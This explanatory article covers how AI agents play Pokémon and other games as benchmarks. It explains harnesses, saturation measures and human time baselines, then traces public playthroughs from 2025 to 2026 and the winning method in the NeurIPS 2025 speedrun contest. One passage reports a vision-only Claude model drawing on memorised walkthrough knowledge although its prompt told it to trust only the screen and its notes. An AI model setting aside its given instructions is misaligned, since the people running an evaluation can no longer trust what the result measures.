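# How quickly game benchmarks for AI agents are solved: Pokémon speedrunning and the effect of concentrated engineering

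## What it means to solve a game benchmark

A benchmark in artificial intelligence is a fixed test that researchers use to compare systems. Many benchmarks are sets of separate questions with known answers. An agentic benchmark places a system (the agent) in an environment where each action changes what it faces next, and the score depends on how far or how fast it gets. Video games suit this purpose because they are cheap to run, it is clear when a player has finished, and so many people have played them that a human standard is easy to find. Since 2025, one of the best-known agentic benchmarks has been Pokémon, a series of role-playing games for Nintendo's handheld consoles. The players are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT.

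Scores on a game can climb quickly once many people work on it. Agents that could barely leave the first town later finish the game, then finish it about as fast as an ordinary person, and occasionally come near an expert's time. How much this progress means for AI in general depends on what caused it and on which of several meanings of "solved" is being used.

### How a language model plays Pokémon

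A language model takes in text, and usually images, and produces text. To let it play a game, a programmer runs the game in an emulator (a program that imitates the console) and writes software that connects the emulator to the model. The model receives a screenshot, writes out its reasoning and names a button. The software presses that button in the emulator and sends back a new screenshot. These steps repeat thousands of times.

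Viewers can watch this loop on Claude Plays Pokémon, a livestream that David Hershey of the AI company Anthropic built to see how its model Claude copes with very long tasks. Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay* described it in April 2025. Claude wrote a paragraph of text before each move. In one, it noted that it had met a wild Zubat, a bat-like creature, while walking to a certain spot, and that it would run away because its strategy was to save its strength. It then pressed a button and received a new picture of the screen. Claude perceived nothing between pictures, so if its character walked into a tree, it could learn this only from the next one.

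No single moment of Pokémon takes much skill. The player walks a character through towns, countryside and caves, catches creatures and trains them in turn-based battles, where choosing the right type of creature (such as water against rock) matters a lot. Eight towns have a gym, and beating the gym's leader earns a badge. All eight badges let the player enter the final league, a series of battles against the strongest trainers, and winning there ends the game. Along the way, the player must get through mazes and complete errands that block the road until the player talks to the right person. Claude sometimes spent days in the maze of Viridian Forest, and one of its more promising runs failed because Claude never figured out that it had to talk to a man named Bill.

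Pokémon games are hard for a machine mostly because they are long. The agent has to remember where it has been and what it was trying to do, and recover from its mistakes. Whole games are also slow and expensive to run, so researchers often stop at the first badge. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) divides that opening stretch of Pokémon Emerald into 15 milestones, and even there an agent can use millions of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

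### The harness

The software between the model and the game is the harness, which some researchers call a scaffold. Karten and colleagues sort its parts under four headings:

- State representation covers what the model receives about the game. This may be little more than the picture on the screen, or it may include data from the game's memory: the character's position, the squares it can walk on, the health of its team.
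- Tools are the things the model can do. Pressing buttons is the minimum; some harnesses add a pathfinder that walks the character to a chosen spot, or let the model write and run its own code.
- Memory is necessary because a model can take in only so much text at once, and thousands of rounds overflow that limit. Harnesses therefore keep summaries, notepads or marked maps.
- Feedback is whatever helps the agent judge its own play. Many systems just act and look again. Karten and colleagues' own harness adds a separate critic, which reviews the results of actions and triggers a change of plan.

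They also list fine-tuning, meaning further training of the model, but that changes the player itself and leaves the surrounding software alone.

An invented example shows how much the harness matters. A character in a town has to enter the gym, whose door is four squares to the right and three up, behind a fence with a gap at its left end. A light harness supplies the screenshot, the buttons and a notepad. The model must pick out the gym among similar buildings, judge the distance in squares, notice the fence and plan a detour. If it is one square off, it walks into the fence, gets back a nearly identical picture and has to work out that the step failed. Reaching the door might take fifteen decisions, and any of them can go wrong. A heavy harness supplies the coordinates of the character and of a door labelled "gym", together with a tool that walks to any coordinates. The model only has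 to decide to go to the gym, and a decades-old shortest-path algorithm finds the gap in the fence. Both agents get inside, but the light harness tests eyesight and spatial reasoning, while the heavy one tests little more than whether the model knows where to go next. If the prompt also includes a route guide, the model is given that knowledge too.

Such help is legitimate. Current models have had trouble reading pixel art, so Hershey gave Claude an overlay on the screen and a way to read the game's memory. He chose not to program a route because that would have tested only Claude's ability to follow instructions, which he told Engadget everyone already knew it had. Other builders set different limits on help, so a Pokémon score always reflects both the model and its harness.

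### Thresholds, ceilings and saturation

People who call a benchmark solved may mean that a system has passed some threshold, that a system has reached the highest possible score, or that scores no longer distinguish the systems they want to compare. These can happen at different times.

A threshold is a chosen point, such as earning the first badge or matching an average player's time. The scoring rule sets the ceiling. An agent that passes all 15 milestones scores 100%, and better play can't raise that score. Whether a benchmark still distinguishes systems depends on which systems are being compared, and it can do so long after they pass a threshold. The best chess programs passed the human champion long ago, for example, and rating lists still rank them against one another.

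In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation without reference to human performance, for much the same reason. They call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest that seems attainable. If the top models' scores are bunched well below that point, they call it stagnation, and a new kind of model may spread the scores apart again.

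They measure the bunching with an index. Let $s_1$ be the best score and $s_5$ the fifth best, both as fractions, on a test of $n$ items. Then

$$SE_\Delta=\sqrt{\frac{s_1(1-s_1)+s_5(1-s_5)}{\sqrt{n}}},\qquad S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{SE_\Delta}\right)^{2}\right].$$

$SE_\Delta$ estimates how large a gap chance alone might produce. The textbook formula divides by $n$, but Akhtar and colleagues divide by $\sqrt{n}$ so that very large tests do not dominate. The index $S$ is near 0 when the observed gap is much larger than $SE_\Delta$ and near 1 when it is much smaller. On a test of 100 items with a best score of 95%, a fifth-best score of 60% gives an $S$ of about 0.01, and a fifth-best score of 90% gives 0.83. Scores of 30% and 28% give 0.99, even though such a test is far from solved. The index uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so one has to check separately how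 high that score is.

The formula assumes an average over many items, but a playthrough of Pokémon is a single very long item, and the noise shows up only when the same system plays again. That noise can be large. In Karten and colleagues' tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes to reach the first badge with the same harness.

The choice of score also matters. In *SPEEDRUNBENCH* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), three recent models all reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue, but the slowest needed about three times as many game frames as the fastest. A benchmark that has saturated on completion can therefore still distinguish models by speed, and Fujinuma and colleagues expect speed to remain informative for longer than completion.

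### Human times and speedrunning

Three thresholds are useful for Pokémon. The completion threshold is reaching the end of the game, or a fixed point in it, at any speed. The average-player threshold is getting there as fast as an ordinary person, and the speedrunner threshold is getting there as fast as an expert who practises finishing the game quickly. For the first gym of Pokémon Emerald, Karten and colleagues give times of 1 hour 22 minutes for the average player and 18 minutes for their best speedrunner.

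Dividing the agent's time by a human's gives a convenient ratio, as long as the human is specified. An agent that takes 90 minutes takes 1.1 times as long as the average player, which sounds like near-parity, but 5 times as long as the speedrunner. Both baselines can also change, since an average depends on who was playing and how well they knew the game, and speedrunners keep improving their records.

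Speedrunners plan a route through a game, rehearse it, and post recordings to public leaderboards, where moderators check them. Each run follows the rules of a category. "Any%" requires only reaching the ending, "100%" requires completing everything, and "glitchless" forbids exploiting programming errors. A time means little without its category. In Super Mario Bros. 3, for example, a glitch can bring up the ending in about a fifth of a second. Fujinuma and colleagues cite an any% glitchless record of 1 hour 43 minutes 40 seconds for Pokémon Red and Blue.

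That is a real-time record, set by a person playing from start to finish in one go. Makers of tool-assisted speedruns instead advance an emulator one frame at a time, save and reload, and redo each passage until they can't make it any faster. The result is a trace, a complete sequence of button inputs that anyone can replay. Speedrunners don't let these runs compete with real-time ones, and the same distinction applies to AI agents. An agent that plays live from screenshots is roughly comparable to a human playing in real time, but one that may edit and replay a trace hundreds of times is working like the maker of a tool-assisted run, so comparing it with a real-time human record gives it an unfair advantage. Fujinuma and colleagues test agents in both ways and use real-time human records as the reference for both.

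### What the clock counts

Wall-clock time is all elapsed time, including the time a model takes to compute its actions. Game time counts only the frames the game has run. The Game Boy shows about 60 frames a second, so the human record of roughly 40,435 frames to the first badge of Pokémon Blue is a little over eleven minutes.

If the emulator never stops, the two clocks agree. In the well-known public playthroughs, however, the harness paused the game while the model generated its next action. Gemini 2.5 Pro's run through Pokémon Blue took about 406 hours of wall-clock time, about 235 times the speedrunning record for the full game, and presumably generating actions took much of that time. A run can also be measured by its number of actions and its cost.

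Suppose three agents play until they earn the same badge, in an emulator that pauses while they choose each action. Quick is a fast model that presses one button at a time. Careful is a slow reasoning model that plans a better route. Guided has a pathfinder, so a whole walk counts as one action. All the figures are invented.

| Agent | Actions | Thinking per action | Game time | Wall-clock time | Cost |
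|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 3,000 | 1 second | 60 min | 110 min | $30 |
| Careful | 900 | 20 seconds | 45 min | 345 min | $90 |
| Guided | 600 | 10 seconds | 50 min | 150 min | $12 |

Quick is fastest by wall-clock time, Careful is fastest by game time, and Guided takes the fewest actions and costs the least. The agents rank in a different order on each of these four measures. If the emulator kept running while the agents thought, Careful would lose its lead in game time, because its 300 minutes of thinking would count too. The organisers of a 2025 speedrunning contest for AI agents did keep the game running, and the team that finished in the fewest steps came fifth by time.

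Action counts are the hardest to compare across projects. Some harnesses accept a string of button presses as one action, and Karten and colleagues found that "steps", "actions" and "turns" have no shared definitions across Pokémon projects. The reported number of steps a model took to finish the game can't be compared with another project's figure without knowing what each project counted.

### Two reasons for a rising score

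Suppose no agent can finish Pokémon in the spring, but one finishes it in the autumn. General models may have improved. If so, the autumn model reads the screen better and holds on to a plan for longer, and it would probably do better at other long tasks too. Alternatively, people may have spent the summer working on Pokémon. They may have watched where the agent got stuck, then added a map and a pathfinder, written a guide to the route, or trained a small network on that part of the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error in pursuit of a numerical reward. This work can raise the score just as much but be of very little use outside the game.

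Claude Plays Pokémon progressed through both engineering and better models. Hershey told Engadget that getting an early version out of the character's house and to Professor Oak, who hands out the first creature, took him "some ungodly number of hours tinkering". He also returned to the project with each major new Claude model, but didn't see what he called "signs of life" until Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. He acknowledged that a slightly better model with a few extra skills might beat the game, after which it would no longer be an interesting benchmark.

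Researchers can separate the two causes by changing the model while keeping the harness fixed, or the reverse. They can also test both on a game that nobody has prepared for. The separation is still imperfect, because a general model can improve at one game in particular. Pokémon has been popular for thirty years, and the text that models learn from includes many online guides to it. Claude knew the names of the gym leaders and the order in which to fight them before it started playing.

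## Public playthroughs of Pokémon, 2025 to 2026

Most of what people know about AI systems playing whole Pokémon games comes from three channels on the livestreaming site Twitch. Hershey opened Claude Plays Pokémon in February 2025. He took part of the idea from Twitch Plays Pokémon, a 2014 experiment in which, according to Engadget, 1.16 million people steered a single game of Red by typing commands into a chat box. They finished the game in 392 hours. Two freelance developers soon built rival channels, Joel Zhang for Google's Gemini models and Jonathan Verron for OpenAI's GPT models. The companies later gave both developers some support, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in January 2026. Each of the three developers had free use of only one company's models, and a full game is expensive, so by late 2025 nobody had run all the models through a full game with the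 same harness.

The games also differ a little. Red and Blue are nearly identical, FireRed is a 2004 remake of Red, and Crystal is a longer sequel.

### The first completions

Claude 3.7 Sonnet earned three badges in about 35,000 actions in a test that Anthropic published when it released the model. It did worse on the public stream, where its second attempt ended after 35,000 actions with two badges and a later one took more than 200,000 actions to earn three. *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (Julian Bradshaw, 2025) estimates from the stream's pace that 35,000 actions took perhaps 140 hours. Each action is one round of the loop and often includes several paragraphs of reasoning.

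Claude spent much of that time in a few places. On the second attempt it needed 78 hours to get out of Mt. Moon, a cave with a handful of levels. On the third it lost a battle there, and the game sent its character back to the previous town, as it does after any defeat. Claude treated the cave as already crossed and deleted its notes on the route. In Cerulean City, the next stop, it spent dozens of hours looking for the way out, which leads through a house and down a path. Then, as GamesRadar+ reported in *An AI's mission to teach itself Pokemon Red*, it jumped off a ledge and landed back in the city.

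Zhang, who doesn't work for Google, began streaming Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Pokémon Blue on 28 March 2025, and Google described the result in its technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025). Gemini finished the game on 2 May after 813 hours, during which Zhang kept changing the harness as difficulties came up. On 22 May he started a new game with a finished harness that he left unchanged, and Gemini completed it in 406.5 hours. The figure of about 406 hours that people usually quote covers only this second run and excludes the time Zhang spent developing the harness during the first.

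The number of actions fell proportionally more than the hours did, from about 106,500 to 36,800, so the average time per action rose from 27 to 40 seconds. It is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the harness, because Zhang also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the faster run included Seafoam Islands, a difficult optional dungeon that the slower run skipped.

This harness gave Gemini a lot of help. According to The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue*, the harness supplied data from the game's memory, a text map of the explored areas, and two helpers that Gemini could call, one for planning routes and one for boulder-pushing puzzles. Both helpers were copies of Gemini with their own prompts. For part of the game Zhang removed the screenshots, and Gemini played roughly as well without them, so finishing Blue this way barely tested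 its ability to interpret images.

Zhang's changes during the 813-hour run drew complaints of cheating. He replied on the channel's page that the framework was still in development, as Bradshaw noted in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (2025). Keeping the harness unchanged during the later run only partly addresses the complaint, because Zhang had already spent five weeks fixing problems that got Gemini stuck in the same game, Pokémon Blue.

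OpenAI's o3 finished Red in mid-2025 with a similarly elaborate harness. It took 18,184 steps, each a round of the model's loop, and about 388 hours by one viewer's count, close to the Twitch crowd's time. GPT-5 then finished in 6,470 steps, as TechRadar reported in *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*, though the article mistook these for steps that the character walks.

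Both channels then moved on to sequels. In late 2025 Zhang streamed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Pro playing Crystal side by side, and he described the race in *Gemini 3 Pro vs 2.5 Pro in Pokemon Crystal*. Gemini 3 Pro collected all 16 badges, won the league and beat a hidden final opponent in a seven-hour battle, while Gemini 2.5 Pro got four badges. Quantum Zeitgeist, in *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, gave estimates of the speed-up ranging from twofold to eightfold. That range is hard to narrow because each model had only one run and the older model didn't finish. Still, a twelve-badge gap in the same race is decent evidence that the model had improved. Gemini 3 Pro took about 424 hours to finish Crystal and GPT-5.1 took 108 hours on Verron's channel, but that gap is much harder to interpret because the two models had different harnesses.

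### Successive Claudes at the same obstacles

Claude meanwhile fell behind on the test that Anthropic had popularised. Sonnet 4, Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 took less time than 3.7 Sonnet to reach the point where that model had got stuck, but they got no further. Hershey kept the harness comparatively light and did little to help when a model stalled for months. That is probably why Claude lost the race, but it also makes his channel the most useful of the three for seeing what a new model changes.

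One long-standing obstacle in Red was a small tree that the player has to remove with a move called Cut to reach the fourth gym. Opus 4.5, which took over the stream in November 2025, had identified Cut as relevant to getting in, but it spent about four days, or 8,000 steps, walking around the top of the gym and trying to pass through walls and cut through the roof. The tree was clearly visible in some of its screenshots. Once it walked past the tree while reasoning about how to find an open path, then recognized it a few minutes later on the way back. Eventually it left to do the Team Rocket Hideout, another place where earlier Claudes had stalled. When it returned more than 13,000 steps later, it found the right tree almost at once.

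Opus 4.7, the model on the stream in spring 2026, could see such trees but didn't always realise it could cut them. That detail comes from *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* (2026), which a friend of Bradshaw's wrote and Bradshaw edited.

Opus 4.5 lost far more time in Silph Co., an office tower with many floors. To get through it, the player needs a Card Key that lies on the ground in an out-of-the-way spot, but Opus 4.5 had somehow come to believe that things on the ground were worthless. It checked the same floors for weeks. It rarely noticed the key, and when it did, it often dismissed it as an irrelevant character, even though the harness labeled people and items with text. Then on one visit it picked the key up, for no reason viewers could see. By then it had spent just over 50,000 steps in Silph Co., compared with 29,000 on the whole game before that. Opus 4.7 mistook a locked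 door in the same building for a conveyor belt, so it couldn't work out where to use the key. But it gave up sooner, did something else, and solved the problem when it returned.

The last obstacle was Victory Road, a cave just before the final league where the player pushes boulders onto switches. Opus 4.5 reached it after roughly 200,000 steps, including 112,000 in a single mansion. Opus 4.6 reached it in about 30,000 steps but then spent months there. It solved the first puzzle by pushing the boulder onto every square it could reach, which became impractical as the puzzles got larger.

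Bradshaw's friend thought that neither model could see the switches. A viewer who commented on the article disagreed, at least about Opus 4.6. The viewer said that the model often remarked that one floor tile looked different, but took it for an item or decoration and ignored it. According to the viewer, the model once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, which helped it with the puzzles that followed until it deleted the note while cleaning up its memory. If the viewer is right, better vision alone would not have solved the problem.

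Opus 4.7 saw the switches and finished the game in May 2026. It still spent nearly a day on one puzzle that only required it to keep pushing the boulder left, although its notes and saved screenshots already recorded a switch in that direction. It was also lucky that none of its creatures had learned Dig, a move that takes the player out of a cave. Earlier Claude models used Dig when they got confused, which reset the puzzles and erased their progress. Viewers disagree about how much this mattered, because Opus 4.7 kept good notes on its boulder solutions and quickly re-solved several puzzles when it had to.

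These episodes are the most useful part of the streams. One model after another got stuck at the same cave and the same tree, anybody could watch why, and then a newer model got through. A benchmark score is much less informative. But the harness changed slightly between models. For Opus 4.7, Hershey added a tool for zooming in on part of the screen and another for storing screenshots, and he allowed longer strings of buttons in one step. Over the preceding versions he had also removed some things, including a second copy of Claude that criticised the first one's play, some hints about the graphics, and general advice in the prompt. The zoom tool mattered little in Victory Road, where Opus 4.7 could see the switches without it. Bradshaw and his friend said nobody knows how older models would do with the new harness, since the game is too long and expensive for such tests.

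The longer button strings make step counts hard to compare even within this one channel. Another viewer thought that Opus 4.7 saved a huge number of steps by queuing more buttons in each, and that it would probably be slower than Opus 4.6 if measured by button presses. It also wandered more. When it had trouble in Rock Tunnel, it left to get a move that lights up dark caves, which didn't help because the harness already marked the walkable squares. The drop in steps therefore overstates the improvement, though reaching the end of the game for the first time is still an improvement.

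Claude was also not the first to finish with so little help. About two months earlier, Gemini had completed Blue on Zhang's stream with a harness that Bradshaw and his friend consider comparable to Claude's. Zhang had removed the map, the ready-made helpers and the data showing which squares the character could enter. Gemini could still write its own pathfinding programs in Python, which some people would count as a large exception.

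### FireRed from screenshots alone

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that the model had beaten Pokémon FireRed with a "minimal, vision-only harness". The caption of an accompanying time-lapse video says the model had no maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. The announcement adds that earlier Claude models needed a complex helper harness. This refers to Hershey's harness or a similar one, which seemed light only in comparison with Gemini's.

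Anthropic published no playing time, step count, cost, number of attempts or full recording for this run. An outside observer estimated the time at just over 50 hours, apparently from only two short edited videos, one of which soon disappeared. The same observer estimated that GPT-5.5, with a heavy harness, took about an hour longer to complete FireRed, and that Opus 4.7 took 325 hours to complete Red. By these estimates, Fable 5 would be more than six times as fast as Opus 4.7, but the two runs used different games and harnesses, and Anthropic hasn't confirmed Fable 5's time. The claim that Fable 5 finished the game also comes from Anthropic, though it is more specific.

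Qingze Hu, a blogger who had already built a minimal Pokémon harness, tried to reproduce the result. In *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, Hu (2026) gave Fable 5 one screenshot per turn, its own notes and a tool for pressing buttons. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the history. The game was a Chinese fan translation of FireRed, the copy Hu had. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns and $65.40, and had reached the road beyond when Hu stopped the run at 2,000 turns, after 6 hours 45 minutes. Hu estimated that finishing the game would cost some thousands of dollars. The run supports Anthropic's claim that the model can play from screenshots, but it is little evidence that the model can get through the long middle of the game, where all the earlier Claudes got stuck.

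Hu then read the model's reasoning. The prompt told Fable 5 not to rely on its memory of Pokémon and to trust only the screen and its notes. But as soon as it had chosen its first creature, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and challenge it. About 140 turns before the game gave it a parcel to deliver, it had noted which city to visit, whom to talk to and what to collect. Later it recognised an opponent from his famous opening line about shorts and tried to recall his team. Hu found the same kind of walkthrough memory for another game in the series in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, a 2,000-turn run that August.

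Older models had such knowledge too. Gemini got out of Cerulean City on its first run because it had memorised that cutting a tree on the east side opens the way. Later Claude models had also memorised this. But the models seem to lack detailed knowledge of individual puzzles, which is one reason Silph Co. and Victory Road took so long.

Viewers who analysed Anthropic's videos suspect that Fable 5's training data included earlier AI playthroughs. Transcripts of a Claude stuck for weeks in Silph Co., followed by the solution, would help the next model more than an ordinary guide. The videos are too short to settle this. When somebody raised a similar suspicion about Opus 4.7, the reply was that Anthropic would surely have trained on the game earlier if it were going to, and that the improvement had been gradual. That reply is reasonable for Opus 4.7 but weaker for Fable 5, which apparently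 went from struggling with FireRed to finishing it in about 50 hours.

### How the times compare with a person's

The table lists the main runs. "Viewers" marks unofficial figures from people who follow the streams.

| Date | Model | Game | Harness | Furthest point | Hours or steps | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feb 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Red | Fairly light | 3 badges | About 35,000 actions, perhaps 140 h | Bradshaw |
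| Mar–May 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Heavy, changed during the run | Finished | 813 h, about 106,500 actions | *Gemini 2.5*; viewers (actions) |
| May–June 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Blue | Heavy, fixed | Finished | 406.5 h, about 36,800 actions | *Gemini 2.5*; viewers (actions) |
| Mid-2025 | o3 | Red | Heavy | Finished | About 388 h, 18,184 steps | Viewers (hours); TechRadar (steps) |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | Red | Heavy | Finished | 6,470 steps | TechRadar |
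| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Crystal | Heavier than Claude's | Finished, with hidden opponent | About 424 h | Quantum Zeitgeist; viewers (hours) |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5.1 | Crystal | Fairly light, with a map | Finished | 108 h, 9,454 steps | Viewers |
| Nov 2025–Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Red | Light | Victory Road | About 230,000 steps | Viewers |
| From Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Red | Light | Victory Road | About 30,000 steps to get there | Bradshaw and his friend |
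| May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Red | Light | Finished | About 325 h | Bradshaw and his friend; viewers (hours) |
| 2026 | GPT-5.5 | FireRed | Heavy | Finished | About 51 h | Viewers |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed | Screenshots only | Finished | Just over 50 h | Anthropic; viewers (hours) |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | FireRed, in Chinese | Screenshots only | 1 badge | 1,785 turns | Hu |

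An average human player is estimated to take about 26 hours to finish Red and 30 to finish FireRed. By wall-clock time, no run in the table with a reported time has met the average-player threshold for a whole game. Gemini's two completions of Blue took about 31 and 16 times as long as the average for Red, and Opus 4.7 took 12.5 times as long. GPT-5.1 took roughly three times as long as a human player to finish Crystal. The two FireRed runs came closest, at about 1.7 times the average, if the unofficial times are right. A year after a run first met the completion threshold in May 2025, the best runs took less than twice as long as an average player, though this was partly due to easier graphics, heavier harnesses or both.

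The human figures are also uncertain. The 26 hours come from HowLongToBeat, a website whose users tend to play a lot of games. One commenter on Bradshaw's article doubted that an average adult would finish in 26 hours, even excluding those who gave up. When he was eight or nine, he couldn't leave the first room of Red because he didn't know that you have to stand on the mat and press down. Other commenters thought the fair comparison was with someone who had read every guide on the internet, or with someone who had never played a video game. A slower human average would match the FireRed runs, but it would have to be twelve times slower to match Opus 4.7.

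Game time might give a different result, because models spend most of their hours thinking. The streams don't report it consistently, and the one figure available for Fable 5 comes from Hu, who states that the game's clock advanced by about 19 minutes during a session of nearly seven hours. Hu also states that the emulator kept running while the model thought. Both statements can be true only if the game stood still most of the time. Until someone publishes a full recording with a frame count, nobody can tell whether Fable 5 plays FireRed faster than a person when thinking time is excluded.

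Agents have beaten a typical human time for a whole game at least once outside Pokémon. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes four agents that finished the game in 27 hours, compared with a human median of 45. However, the agents played on Easy difficulty and acted through programs.

### GPT-6 Astra in Portal

In September 2026, an enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play through Portal, Valve's 3D puzzle game. The player sees each room in first person and gets out by opening pairs of linked doorways on walls, floors and ceilings. An agent playing Portal has to judge depth and to aim, neither of which is needed on Pokémon's flat grid.

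Astra finished Portal in 3,336 tool calls, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The run would have cost $571.18 at OpenAI's list prices, but CozyBlaze's $200 subscription covered it. The harness paused the game while Astra was thinking, then resumed it to carry out a planned sequence of inputs. Besides screenshots, Astra received its character's position, which helps less than a map or a pathfinder would but still removes some of the spatial work that makes the game hard.

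The video lasts about two hours with the pauses cut out, so Astra spent about 22 of its 24 hours thinking. If the game had kept running while Astra thought, Astra would have struggled with puzzles that depend on timing. CozyBlaze published only one completed playthrough and warned against treating it as a benchmark.

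## The Pokémon speedrunning competition of 2025

The public playthroughs used different games, harnesses and ways of measuring time. In the second half of 2025, Karten and colleagues ran the PokéAgent Challenge as part of NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences. It had a battling track, where agents fought one another in Pokémon battles, and a speedrunning track, where they raced through the opening of Pokémon Emerald. All speedrunning entrants played the same part of the game under the same timing rules, but were otherwise mostly free to choose their approach.

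### The rules

Teams could submit speedruns from 7 July to 15 November 2025. A run started in Littleroot Town and ended when the agent completed the last of 15 milestones, defeating Roxanne, the first gym leader. The organisers advertised a race through the whole game but scored only this part. They ranked agents by the number of milestones passed, ranked those that passed all 15 by time, and used the number of actions to break ties.

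Teams received a starter kit with an emulator, a basic language-model agent and software that logged the run. They could rewrite all of it but still had to produce valid logs. The PokéAgent Challenge accepted any method "as long as the final action comes from a neural network", which ruled out a program that only replays a list of button presses. Each team also submitted its code, a video of the run and a short description of its harness.

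The organisers seem to have planned to adjust scores for how much help each agent received. After feedback from the community, they ranked entries only by milestones, time and actions, and left other merits to separate judges' awards. A team that spent three months writing software for these few towns was therefore ranked by the same criteria as one that gave a model some screenshots. This makes the contest a poor way to compare models, though it does show well how far concentrated work can push a score.

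The emulator ran at a fixed speed and didn't pause while the agent was thinking. These delays do little harm within Emerald, because its battles are turn-based and nothing bad happens to a character who stands still. Kondhalkar (2025), in *PokéAgent Challenge (NeurIPS 2025)*, a project description from the University of Hamburg, thought that this suited slow language models. It helps them finish the game but doesn't improve their times, which include all the time they spend thinking.

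### The finishers

More than 100 teams entered across the two tracks. In the speedrunning track, 22 teams made valid submissions and six reached the end. The table lists the times of four of these six, those for which Karten and colleagues give exact times in the text, alongside the two human times.

| Player | Approach | Time | Multiple of average player's time | Multiple of speedrunner's time |
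|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top speedrunner | Human | 18 min | 0.22 | 1.0 |
| Heatz | Scripts, imitation, then RL | 40:13 | 0.49 | 2.2 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | RL | 1:14:43 | 0.91 | 4.2 |
| Average player | Human | 1:22:05 | 1.0 | 4.6 |
| anthonys | Language model with pathfinding | 1:29:17 | 1.09 | 5.0 |
| Deepest | Language model with guidebook and pathfinding | 2:04:29 | 1.52 | 6.9 |

Deepest came fifth. Evelord, a team that also used a language model, finished between anthonys and Deepest. The organisers' chart of the finishers shows only five entrants, plus an agent labelled as the organisers' own simple baseline, which they may have counted as the sixth team.

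Two entries, Heatz and Hamburg PokéRunners, beat the average player, and both used RL. Hamburg PokéRunners took about seven minutes less than the average player, while the best entry that relied on a language model to play took about seven minutes longer. Both times were within 10% of the human average, so a different group of human players, or another run of the same agents, could easily have put both entries ahead of the average or both behind it. Heatz's agent needed less than half the average player's time, so it would still be ahead even if the estimate of that average were off by a good deal.

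No agent met the speedrunner threshold. The winner's project page, *Agent Demonstrations*, estimates the optimal time up to the first gym at about 40 minutes, and the winning run was close to that. The organisers' speedrunner took 18 minutes, so the winning run could still have been much faster.

Karten and colleagues conclude from both tracks that specialists outperform general language models. The results support this, but the gap in the speedrunning track was partly due to counting the time agents spent thinking. Deepest finished in 649 steps and Heatz in 1,608. Dividing the times by the steps gives about 11.5 seconds per step for Deepest and 1.5 for Heatz, whose agent didn't have to write out reasoning before pressing a button. If the game had paused while the agents were thinking, as it did on the streams, the gap would have been smaller.

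Deepest's steps were probably bigger than Heatz's, so its step count is weak evidence that it made the better decisions and lost only because its model was slow. At Heatz's pace, 649 steps would take 16 minutes, which would beat the top speedrunner, and it's hard to believe that Deepest had found a route that good. More likely, its pathfinder packed a long walk into what the organisers counted as a single step.

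### How the winning agent learned to play

Karten and colleagues list Junik Bae as the sole author of the winning entry. A reinforcement learning system can't learn from a reward it never gets, and Bae's method addresses this basic problem. Suppose an agent has eight buttons and gets a reward only after pressing a particular sequence of ten. If it pressed buttons at random, it would succeed about once in a billion tries. In a real Pokémon town, many different walks lead to the same exit, which makes random success more likely, but the distances are also longer.

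Bae first had a language model divide the route into subgoals, such as getting from Littleroot Town to Route 101, the road north of it. For each subgoal, the model also wrote a success test, a small function that reads the state of the game and returns true or false. In this example, the test might check whether the character's current location is Route 101. These tests let the computer check thousands of attempts without anyone watching.

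Next, the language model wrote a script for each subgoal, which took in the state of the game and picked a button. Where the state data left something out, the script could query a smaller vision model (Qwen3-VL-8B) about the picture on the screen. The script ran until the success test returned true or time ran out. If time ran out, the language model looked for the mistake and rewrote either the script or the subgoal. It put logging statements into its scripts so that it could read a short account of what had gone wrong instead of a recording of every frame. Some of the scripts contained a search algorithm for finding short paths.

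At this point the scripts could reach every subgoal, but they were slow, and the rules required a neural network to choose the final action. So Bae trained networks to imitate the scripts. Each network took the contents of the screen as input and learned to predict which button the script had pressed in response.

The last step was reinforcement learning, starting from what the networks had copied. Bae used a deep Q-network, which estimates for each button how much reward will follow if the agent presses it and plays well afterwards. The agent normally presses the button with the highest estimate. The network learns from stored experience, and Bae filled that store with the scripts' successful runs so that it had examples of success to learn from at the start. The script also chose 10% of the buttons early in practice, falling to none by the end. This kept the agent near paths known to work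 while leaving it free to find better ones.

*Agent Demonstrations* reports how much each part contributed on two stretches of the route. Reinforcement learning without the scripts ran out of time on both, so the scripts made learning possible. On the way from Littleroot Town to Route 101, the scripts alone needed 90 steps on average and the final agent needed 56, so reinforcement learning cut the number of steps by 38%. It cut the number needed to leave Professor Birch's laboratory by 13%, from 64 to 56.

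Some of the savings came from tactics that a human speedrunner would recognise, none of which were in the scripts. The agent took shorter routes, avoided trainers it didn't have to fight and ran away from wild Pokémon. It also learned a button combination that skips the screen for nicknaming a new Pokémon.

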